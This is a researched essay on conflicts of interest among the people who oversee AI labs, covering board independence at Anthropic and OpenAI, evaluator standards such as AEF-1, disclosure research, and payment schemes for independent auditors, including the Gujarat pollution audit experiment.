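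When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the Trust formed a majority. By early October one of the Trust-appointed seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three appointed by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could restore the majority by filling the seat, but their right to appoint most of the board does not guarantee that their appointees will be a majority at any given meeting.

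Anthropic applied in late October to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The 2023 design already let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it allowed this because the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

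Trustees who know the people they oversee could take away their powers have a reason to avoid confrontation, even if nobody threatens them. They might save their influence for a more serious dispute, which could be good judgment. But a trustee who decides each year that the current dispute is not serious enough may never oppose the company, while still thinking of herself as willing to.

### Friends on the board

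Stock exchanges and companies usually define an independent director as one with no financial or family ties to the company or its managers. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim asked whether social ties also matter. They studied the boards of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director and the chief executive had attended the same university, had both served in the military, came from the same region, had worked in the same academic discipline or industry, or were connected through a third person. They counted a director with at least two of these links as socially tied to the chief executive.

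By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when Hwang and Kim also excluded socially tied directors. More than a quarter of the boards that met the usual definition therefore failed the stricter one. Boards that met both paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to company results, and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

The higher pay might have another cause, since a well-connected chief executive may be both more valuable to the company and more likely to share links with its directors. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate partly avoided this problem by studying companies whose boards changed because a director had died or retired. They found that ties between directors and the chief executive reduced a company's value, especially where it had few other checks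 on management. They also found that more powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they had ties to.

Friendship can also help a board. Breno Schmidt's *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015) found that investors reacted better to takeovers by companies with friendly boards when the chief executive especially needed advice, and worse when the chief executive mainly needed supervision. A chief executive may tell a friend about a problem sooner. Directors of AI labs have to advise as well as supervise, so a lab could reasonably want some directors who know its managers well.

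These studies measured pay, dismissals and company value, not safety decisions, and none asked directors whether they felt independent. But they show that the usual definition misses ties that matter. Hwang and Kim's method would be hard to use in AI, because the field is small enough that many experts share two links with the head of a lab. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2018, so Christiano has old links to both labs. Counting those links could not show which lab he would favour, if either.

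### Two professors and a billionaire donor

In 2001 shareholders of the software company Oracle sued its chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors, alleging that all four had used inside information to sell shares before Oracle announced disappointing results. Oracle formed a special committee to decide whether the company should pursue the case. Both members, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the share sales. With their lawyers, they interviewed 70 people and wrote a report of more than 1,000 pages recommending that Oracle drop the case.

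The committee members had no shares at stake in the outcome and no family ties to the defendants. But one defendant, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor. He had taught Grundfest, and they served together on the steering committee of a Stanford research institute. Another defendant, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate whose family's foundation had given the university $11.7 million. Ellison had given Stanford millions and had discussed giving much more. The committee's report mentioned only some of this, and the shareholders' lawyers uncovered much of the rest.

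The committee argued that the professors had tenure and that their pay did not depend on donations. In 2003 the Delaware judge, Leo Strine, ruled that the professors had not shown they were independent, and rejected the idea that only money can bias people. He saw no sign that either professor had consciously favoured the defendants, but he thought the question was whether such ties would weigh on someone deciding whether to accuse a colleague and major donors to their university of serious wrongdoing.

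The ruling shows how to test independence without relying on what overseers believe about themselves. The judge looked at the professors' ties and at how hard it would be for someone with those ties to reach the unwelcome conclusion, so the professors could be sincere and still fail. They also had to prove their independence, whereas in most Delaware cases the other side has to prove that a director lacks it. Evidence about friendships is usually incomplete, so whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose.

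A year later, Strine decided the remaining claims in the defendants' favour, and a higher court agreed. The professors' recommendation had therefore been legally sound. This does not make the earlier ruling wrong, because a committee can reach the right answer without being independent, and nobody knew the answer in 2003. But the case shows that the test will sometimes reject people whose judgment was good.

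If OpenAI used this test, its directors could not settle the matter by declaring one another independent. Before the safety committee judged how managers had handled the Hugging Face incident, each member would have to list every link to those managers and persuade an outsider that none of the links mattered. Delaware law has since made independence easier to establish for some transactions. Since 2025, courts must presume that a listed company's director is independent if the board has declared so under stock exchange rules, unless they see substantial evidence against it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, and both plan to list their shares.

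### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were D'Angelo, the researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

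According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that senior managers had brought them concerns about Altman. The directors still depended on managers for information, but they had more than one source. A board that hears only from the chief executive would have trouble discovering that he is misleading it.

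The dismissal is strong evidence that Altman had not captured these directors. They acted against a famous chief executive whom they had worked with for years, and they must have expected a fight. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo received no pay as directors in 2023. But their independence did not give them the power to make the decision last. Employees could leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving.

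Independent directors can make mistakes, so the dismissal does not show that they were right. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded that the directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown in trust, that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In May 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI and Altman against Musk, who plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

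The directors also had ties that could have biased them against Altman. Toner and McCauley had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear advanced AI. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution, and Altman had complained to her about it. These ties don't prove bias, and neither does a business deal with OpenAI.

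Sutskever is the hardest case. He voted to remove Altman, then said within days that he regretted it and signed the employees' letter. In between, he had learned that the dismissal might destroy the company, and colleagues he had worked with for years had put intense pressure on him. Either could explain why he changed his mind, and he may not know how much each contributed.

Every director now knows what happened to the board that dismissed Altman. A director who thinks Altman should go, but keeps quiet because the staff might follow him, is not captured, because her judgment has not shifted. She may still be useless as a check. Her judgment may also shift over time, since people dislike holding a view they never act on, and she may come to believe that he should stay. A board that raises no objections could be quiet for either reason, or because the company is being managed well.

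### How companies influence policy advisers

Policy advisers have less formal power than directors, and their influence is harder to trace. The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 described several ways in which companies affect US policy. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials consider worth discussing, which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and controlling the information that officials receive came up in nine. Cultural capture through status and influence over the media were each mentioned by seven interviewees. The experts mainly worried that AI would go unregulated, that regulation would be weak, or that it would serve some goals at the expense of others.

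Agenda-setting is especially hard for an adviser to detect. Suppose a company's experts persuade officials that the main choice is between voluntary safety testing and a ban on new models. An adviser who compares those two options fairly will find no bias in her reasoning, because the bias comes from leaving out options she never considered, such as compulsory testing or making companies liable for harm.

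Wei and colleagues counted how many experts mentioned each method, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the interviews predate many of the companies' political campaigns. Experts may also talk most about methods they can see. A private conversation that changed an official's mind would be more effective than a public campaign but less likely to come up in an interview.

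Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, funding research and playing down harms. Two researchers independently read each of 100 articles and recorded the mechanisms they found. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. The team identified 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and to get round the law.

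At first, the readers recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the mechanisms they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another team might well have produced a different one.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but 3% of the Reuters reports. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Birhane and colleagues chose the shared articles because they concerned regulation and attempts to influence it, so those percentages cannot show how common either practice is. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

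Some of the 27 mechanisms could also be honest persuasion. For example, a government may repeat the industry's point of view and give less weight to others. An official might do this because of a friendship with a lobbyist or because the industry's evidence was better, and a news report will rarely show which. The list is most useful for deciding where to investigate.

### Fellowships and think tanks

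Members of the US Congress have small staffs, and fellowships bring in specialists whose salaries someone else pays. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in congressional offices. The money went through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs a long-standing fellowship programme. The association denied that the companies influence its fellows.

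A fellow who never speaks to the companies might well be unaffected by their money. But a fellow who hopes to work in AI afterwards has another reason to stay on good terms with them. Patent examiners had no sponsors and still favoured their future employers. Funders can also influence policy without affecting any fellow's judgment. If companies pay for experts in AI and nobody pays for experts in labour law or consumer protection, Congress will get more advice from people who see AI as a technical subject.

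Think tanks have a similar problem. Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were major donors to the think tank New America. In 2017 one of its teams, led by Barry Lynn, praised the European Union for fining Google. Two months later The New York Times reported that New America was parting with the team, after Schmidt expressed displeasure. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google was the reason and said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to work openly with colleagues. Google also denied any part in the decision.

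Even if Slaughter was entirely right, researchers at other think tanks could have concluded that criticising a donor was risky. Researchers who drop a critical paper for this reason know why they dropped it, but those who join their think tank later may find that nobody there writes about the donor and assume that the subject is not interesting.

Corporate money does not always prevent criticism. Birhane and colleagues list the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency among the research meetings that large technology companies sponsor, and they published their own study there. A sponsor may tolerate criticism because it makes the event more credible, so one harsh paper is weak evidence about how the money affects the rest of the programme.

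### Moves between labs and government

Birhane and colleagues found ten reported cases of people with conflicting roles in government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four, an official still owned a stake in a company while in office. Cédric O, a well-known French example, is a former minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI lab Mistral. His move created a tie to the company, but it is not evidence that he favoured Mistral as a minister.

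Officials also join the bodies that oversee labs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and sits on its safety committee. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, was one of Anthropic's first trustees but stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Stepping down did not require him to show, or even suspect, that he had been biased.

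Christiano holds both kinds of position at once. He left Anthropic's Trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI institute, now called CAISI, and was still a senior technical adviser there when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him. According to the Foundation, he will withdraw from all OpenAI-related matters at CAISI and from all of CAISI's model evaluations. That includes evaluations of competitors' models, since their results could affect OpenAI's position.

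Outsiders can check whether he follows the restriction more easily than whether he is impartial. CAISI could publish a list of the evaluations he took part in, so anyone could see whether he had complied. But the restriction cannot stop colleagues who respect him from wondering what he would think of a harsh finding about OpenAI. His government work might also make him a stricter director, because he has tested models without relying on a lab's account of them. Nothing in his record so far shows whether any of these effects has occurred.

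### Is there anyone else to ask?

Defenders of these arrangements reply that few people understand advanced AI, and that most of those who do work at the labs, used to work there, or have friends there. If governments and boards excluded everyone with such ties, they would often choose people who could not tell a serious problem from a trivial one.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked their predecessors' experience in AI safety. A director who does not understand a test has to trust the manager who explains it, which can make her more dependent on the lab than an old friendship with someone there would. Paul Christiano, who helped develop one of the main methods for training AI models on human feedback, would be harder to mislead about it.

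The argument is much weaker for some ties than for others. Someone who has done safety research at a lab will have learned things that an overseer needs to know, and that experience cannot be separated from the friendships formed there. Owning shares in a chip supplier does not help a director judge whether a model is safe, and she could sell them. The customers on OpenAI's board know how businesses use AI, and running a bank is good preparation for dealing with regulators. But OpenAI could find people with that experience at companies that do not buy its products.

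Some oversight also needs little knowledge of AI. An accountant can check whether a lab spent what it promised on safety. A lawyer can check whether a committee approved a release before it happened, and a security specialist from another industry can test whether agents can leave an isolated environment. Boards can find many more people without ties to answer questions like these. They could use experts with close ties only for questions that no one else can answer, and let other people decide how much weight to give the answers.

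The shortage is also partly due to labs being able to pay far more than governments or universities, so people who might have become independent experts take jobs at labs instead. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and outside the industry, with funding that does not come from the companies. This would take years, and the best candidates would still get offers from labs.

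The usual remedies for conflicts of interest remove the expertise they are meant to protect. One of the country's most experienced model evaluators works at CAISI, but he can no longer evaluate any models for the government because he now sits on OpenAI's board.

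## What disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules can reveal

Conflict-of-interest rules can identify evaluators who are exposed to influence. A disclosure form can show that an evaluator used to work at a lab, but not whether she would have written a harsher report if she had never worked there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 evaluators have a recorded tie to the lab they judge, and that 12 of those 40 are captured. Six of the other 60 are also captured, through unrecorded ties. Learning that an evaluator has a recorded tie then raises the probability that she is captured from 18% to 30%, and learning that she has none lowers it to 10%. Excluding everyone with a recorded tie would remove 12 captured evaluators and 28 independent ones, and leave six captured ones.

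### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose funders and staff Bak-Coleman had criticised in November, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that it founded and chairs the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the other founding members, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. METR has a small contract to advise that office, but this tie is not by itself a reason to think the standard didn't deserve the endorsement.

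Much of AEF-1 concerns the conditions an evaluator needs to do good work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, list enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and control over what to test and how to present the results. On conflicts of interest, the standard has five main provisions:

- The lab must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially.
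- People who own shares in the lab directly, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it.
- The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the lab holds in it.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor.
- The evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

Evaluators fill in the checklist about themselves. Medical researchers also report their own conflicts, but a reader can look up an American doctor in Open Payments, where companies report what they paid. AI evaluation has no such register. If labs had to publish what they gave each evaluator, including fees, free tokens and job offers, readers would not have to rely on evaluators to remember everything and decide what was relevant.

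### Bak-Coleman's objections

In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

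After the first post, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The closest thing to a reply to the second post is an open letter that came before it, the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter presents AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and says that far more work is necessary.

**Recent jobs and pending offers.** The checklist's question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the lab or a competitor, so Bak-Coleman is right that an evaluator could truthfully answer "No" a week after leaving the lab or a week before joining it. Scientific journals' rules usually cover past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The cutoff is arbitrary, since a friendship from an old job can last much longer, but authors only have to remember dates, not judge what matters.

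Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. None of these is evidence of a biased finding. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures for the job talks, so METR told its readers more than the question required, which a less careful evaluator might not have done.

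**Competitors.** The ban on control applies to the lab under evaluation, so a rival lab could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the tie did bias Goodfire, its findings on OpenAI might be too harsh rather than too mild.

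The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist's tie to a company counts if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline covers. Panellists with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

AEF-1 covers shares that an evaluator's immediate family owns, but friends and former colleagues come, at most, under the general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. The evaluator then has to decide whether a friendship is relevant. If she believes it hasn't affected her, she can leave it out in good faith, but people are poor judges of how their friendships affect them. A factual question would work better, such as whether she has been on holiday or shared a home with anyone who works on the model. Many people would find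 that intrusive, and it would still miss colleagues she admires but doesn't have such close ties to.

An evaluator who wants a lab to invite her back has a reason to be gentle this time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and the standard's design supports the criticism, because it covers one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues cite work by Meredith Whittaker on how researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them. Disclosure would not help much here, because nearly all embedded evaluators hope to keep their access, and a statement saying so would not help a reader tell the captured ones from the rest.

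The tie between evaluator and lab has to become weaker. A contract could guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed period that the lab cannot cut short. The AI Evaluator Forum wants labs to protect evaluators from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, and wants funding to continue after an unflattering report, but labs can decline these requests.

AEF-1's ownership provisions cover who owns the evaluator but not what its donors own. A charity could fund an evaluation of a lab in which its main donor is a large shareholder, and Bak-Coleman objects that the evaluator would not have to disclose the shares. Evaluators could ask their largest donors about their stakes in labs and publish the answers. A grant may still give a donor less influence over an evaluator than free computing gives a lab. In their study of African AI evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues treat charitable grants as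 under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period. The donor can still decline to renew a grant. They treat computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

Bak-Coleman also compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and methods. A more serious complaint is that AEF-1's 39 references are nearly all about AI and include none of the long-standing research on conflicts of interest. This matters because other fields have already closed some of these gaps.

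### How disclosure can make advice worse

Even with complete disclosure, readers would still have to work out how much to discount a report. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published experiments suggesting that disclosure can leave people worse off. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes the experiments and later research on them.

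In one experiment, participants guessed amounts such as the value of the coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who knew more than they did. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, their advice became more biased. Participants discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra bias.

Suppose, for example, that the jar contains $16 (all the numbers here are invented). Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20, and the guesser subtracts $3 and says $17, which is $1 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $25, and the guesser subtracts twice as much, $6, but says $19, which is $3 too high.

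Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who has warned the listener, who can now look after himself, may feel less obliged to hold back. This effect, called moral licensing, need not be conscious. Advisers may also exaggerate on purpose because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

The guessers knew that the adviser wanted a high number. A reader of an AI evaluation has a harder task, because the reader often can't tell which way an evaluator's ties would bias the evaluation.

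Cain, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found another side effect of disclosure. People who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it might look like an accusation. The pressure eased if they could decide out of the adviser's sight, so a lab's directors might do better to discuss an evaluator's report after the evaluator has left the room.

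Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback on past advice and advisers had reputations to protect. In an experiment by Church and Kuang, disclosure helped when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah found that it can remind people of a professional duty to put clients first.

Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to see. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so the feedback showed listeners that the adviser had lied. Church and Kuang acknowledged that bad advisers in their experiment were certain to lose money once a listener chose to impose the penalty. In some of Sah's experiments, the financial advisers had a plausible excuse for bad advice and the medical advisers did not, which could explain the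 difference between them. When Sah removed the excuse from both groups, the result concerned deliberate lying. These liars do not resemble a doctor who sincerely thinks her sponsor's drug is best, or an evaluator who sincerely thinks "robust" is the right word.

Cain was defending Cain's own earlier work, but anyone can check these criticisms against the designs of the experiments. The criticism also applies partly to the original studies, since some of those advisers knowingly exaggerated too, as Cain and Banker admit. We therefore still know little about how disclosure affects someone who is sincerely biased. In AI oversight, disclosure should help most where mistakes come to light quickly, and least with predictions about rare disasters.

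### Recusal, cooling-off and rotation

An overseer can recuse herself instead of only disclosing a tie. Recusal works well for shares because owning them triggers it, whether or not she suspects she is biased. With friendships, recusal usually depends on her doubting her own fairness, so the people who most need to stand aside may be the last to offer. The cardiologists' compromise of letting panellists with ties speak but not vote keeps their expertise, but a respected panellist can still sway the colleagues who vote.

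A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between a lab and its overseers. It gives loyalties time to fade when someone arrives from a lab, and it makes leniency less valuable to an evaluator who might leave for one, because the lab cannot hire her soon after her report. The favouritism that patent examiners showed to future employers is a good argument for such a rule. But job prospects also made credit analysts at Moody's more accurate, so a long ban could remove a reason to do careful work. Some qualified evaluators might also refuse the job if it barred them from working at the labs for years. A narrower rule would forbid job talks with a lab during an evaluation and for several months afterwards. Both the evaluator and the lab's recruiters would know whether they were breaking it.

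Rotation limits how long an overseer stays with one lab. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on her noticing that she has grown too comfortable. The evidence from Dutch supervisors that rotation works is weak, and it may do even less in AI, since an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI will meet people with much the same training and outlook. Her replacement will also rely heavily on the lab's staff for explanations in the first few months.

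### Who pays the evaluator

Several US proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI systems. In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues argue that those designing such a licensing scheme should treat evaluators' bias as foreseeable and plan for it, because expertise and good intentions don't prevent it. They note that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it.

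Kalkar and colleagues worry mainly that AI labs choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies instead pay compulsory fees into a fund. American companies already pay such fees to finance the body that oversees their auditors. An administrator controlled by neither the AI companies nor the evaluators would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

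An arrangement that depends on a company's goodwill is weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot dismiss a member without the trustees' consent. But the money was meant to last six years, and the board needs Meta to keep adding more.

Kalkar and colleagues would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling the companies they audit some of the services they used to sell them. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies. Anthropic counts the consulting company Accenture among its evaluators, so Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic would matter under either rule.

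All of Kalkar's team belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations like theirs could gain from a compulsory fund. But the case for having labs fund evaluators without choosing them does not depend on the team's word, because an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested a similar arrangement. In AI, the administrator would have to choose from a small pool of evaluators, many of whom share friends and beliefs with lab staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Miranda Bogen and others that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". No disclosure form has a good question about evaluators' political and ideological conflicts, and Kalkar and colleagues call for more research on how to measure them.

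These rules differ in how much they depend on the overseer noticing a problem:

| Rule | What triggers it | Must the overseer notice a problem? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing specified ties | A question about shares, jobs or dates | No, but she must answer truthfully | A tie the form leaves out |
| Disclosing "relevant" conflicts | Her view of what is relevant | Yes | A friendship she thinks harmless |
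| Recusal for shares | Ownership | No | Loyalty to former colleagues |
| Voluntary recusal | Doubt about her own fairness | Yes | Bias she cannot feel |
| Cooling-off period | The date of a job | No | Hope of a job after the period ends |
| Rotation | Time spent at one lab | No | An outlook the whole field shares |
| Separate payer | How the fund collects and spends money | No | Dependence on the lab for access |

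### What the new laws say about independence

California's SB 813 would let organisations become IVOs by showing a state agency their "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but it would not require any lab to use one. Kalkar and colleagues list the bill as enacted in September 2026, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed in that session. The two accounts may concern different drafts, since AI Frontiers describes a version that would have had the attorney general accredit the certifiers and would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

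Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not specify who decides whether an auditor qualifies. The strength of this requirement will depend largely on whether an auditor paid by the lab it audits can count as financially independent.

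The federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to undergo assessments every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. An IVO could lose its licence if the department found it too lenient. But the developers would hire the IVOs themselves, so a strict IVO could run out of customers. Another bill, Ohio's HB 628, would let the state revoke the licence of an IVO whose independence was compromised.

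The terms that Kalkar and colleagues quote from these measures don't mention friendship, shared beliefs or the hope of a job. Legislators could hardly ban friendship or shared beliefs, but they could require evaluators to record recent jobs and any current talks about a new job.

### Insurers in place of chosen auditors

Supporters of IVOs argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers objects that verifiers will compete for the labs' business, which rewards leniency. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk.

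Suppose a lab's models have a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage. A fair premium, ignoring costs and profit, would be $20 million a year. An insurer whose staff have grown fond of the lab and sincerely estimate the chance at 1% would charge $10 million and lose an average of $10 million a year.

This does not require the insurer's staff to notice their bias. In the bargaining experiments, rewarding people for accuracy did not make their guesses impartial, and underwriters may be no better at correcting themselves. But an insurer that keeps making the same mistake will eventually run short of money, and its owners have a reason to look for the mistake before then.

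"Eventually" may be too late, because with a 2% annual risk there is about an 82% chance that nothing happens in ten years. During that time, the lenient insurer looks efficient and takes customers from stricter ones. Insurance also works poorly for the largest disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. A company with $5 billion would lose the same amount in a $100 billion disaster as in a $5 billion one, so it has little financial reason to tell those two risks apart.

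## Measuring capture from the judgments overseers make

To find out whether ties to a lab have changed overseers' judgments, an oversight body has to compare the judgments of overseers who have such ties with those of overseers who do not.

### What a gap between two groups contains

Imagine that evaluators with friends at the labs judge 70% of safeguards adequate, and evaluators without such friends judge 50% adequate. The gap of 20 percentage points does not measure capture, because friendship is only one of the differences between the groups:

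gap = effect of the tie + difference in who acquires ties + difference in what they know

Evaluators who already thought well of the labs may have been more likely to make friends there, which might account for 8 of the 20 points. Friends at a lab may also have shown them logs that outsiders never saw, which might account for another 7. The friendships themselves would then have shifted their verdicts by the remaining 5 points.

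In symbols, let J(t, e) be the judgment an evaluator would make with a tie (t = 1) or without one (t = 0), after seeing evidence e. Insiders see evidence b and outsiders see evidence a. Writing E for an average over a group, the gap is

E[J(1, b) | tied] − E[J(0, a) | untied]

and it is the sum of

- E[J(1, b) − J(0, b) | tied], the effect of the tie
- E[J(0, a) | tied] − E[J(0, a) | untied], the difference in who acquires ties
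- E[J(0, b) − J(0, a) | tied], the difference in what they know.

Random assignment removes systematic differences between the people who acquire ties and those who don't. If 40 evaluators apply to work inside a lab and a lottery picks 20, the two groups' prior views should differ only by chance. The best prescribing studies had no lottery, so they compared each doctor with herself. Giving everyone the same evidence file makes a and b identical, which removes the difference in what they know.

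Giving both groups the same file also hides one way a tie affects evaluators. The captured evaluator in the earlier example failed to ask for the logs, a mistake she could not have made if they were already in her file. Researchers could therefore leave something important out of the file, let both groups request more documents, and count how many people in each group ask for what is missing.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

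*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large experiment on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The High Court there had ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

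The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of the plants went on hiring their own auditors. At the other 233, chosen at random, the economists changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
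4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported illegal levels of airborne particles in 7% of cases, but the back-checks found them in 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

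The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, but 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the difference did not arise simply because better auditors had moved to the new system.

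The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The fall was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk. The size of the fall is uncertain, because it roughly halves if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

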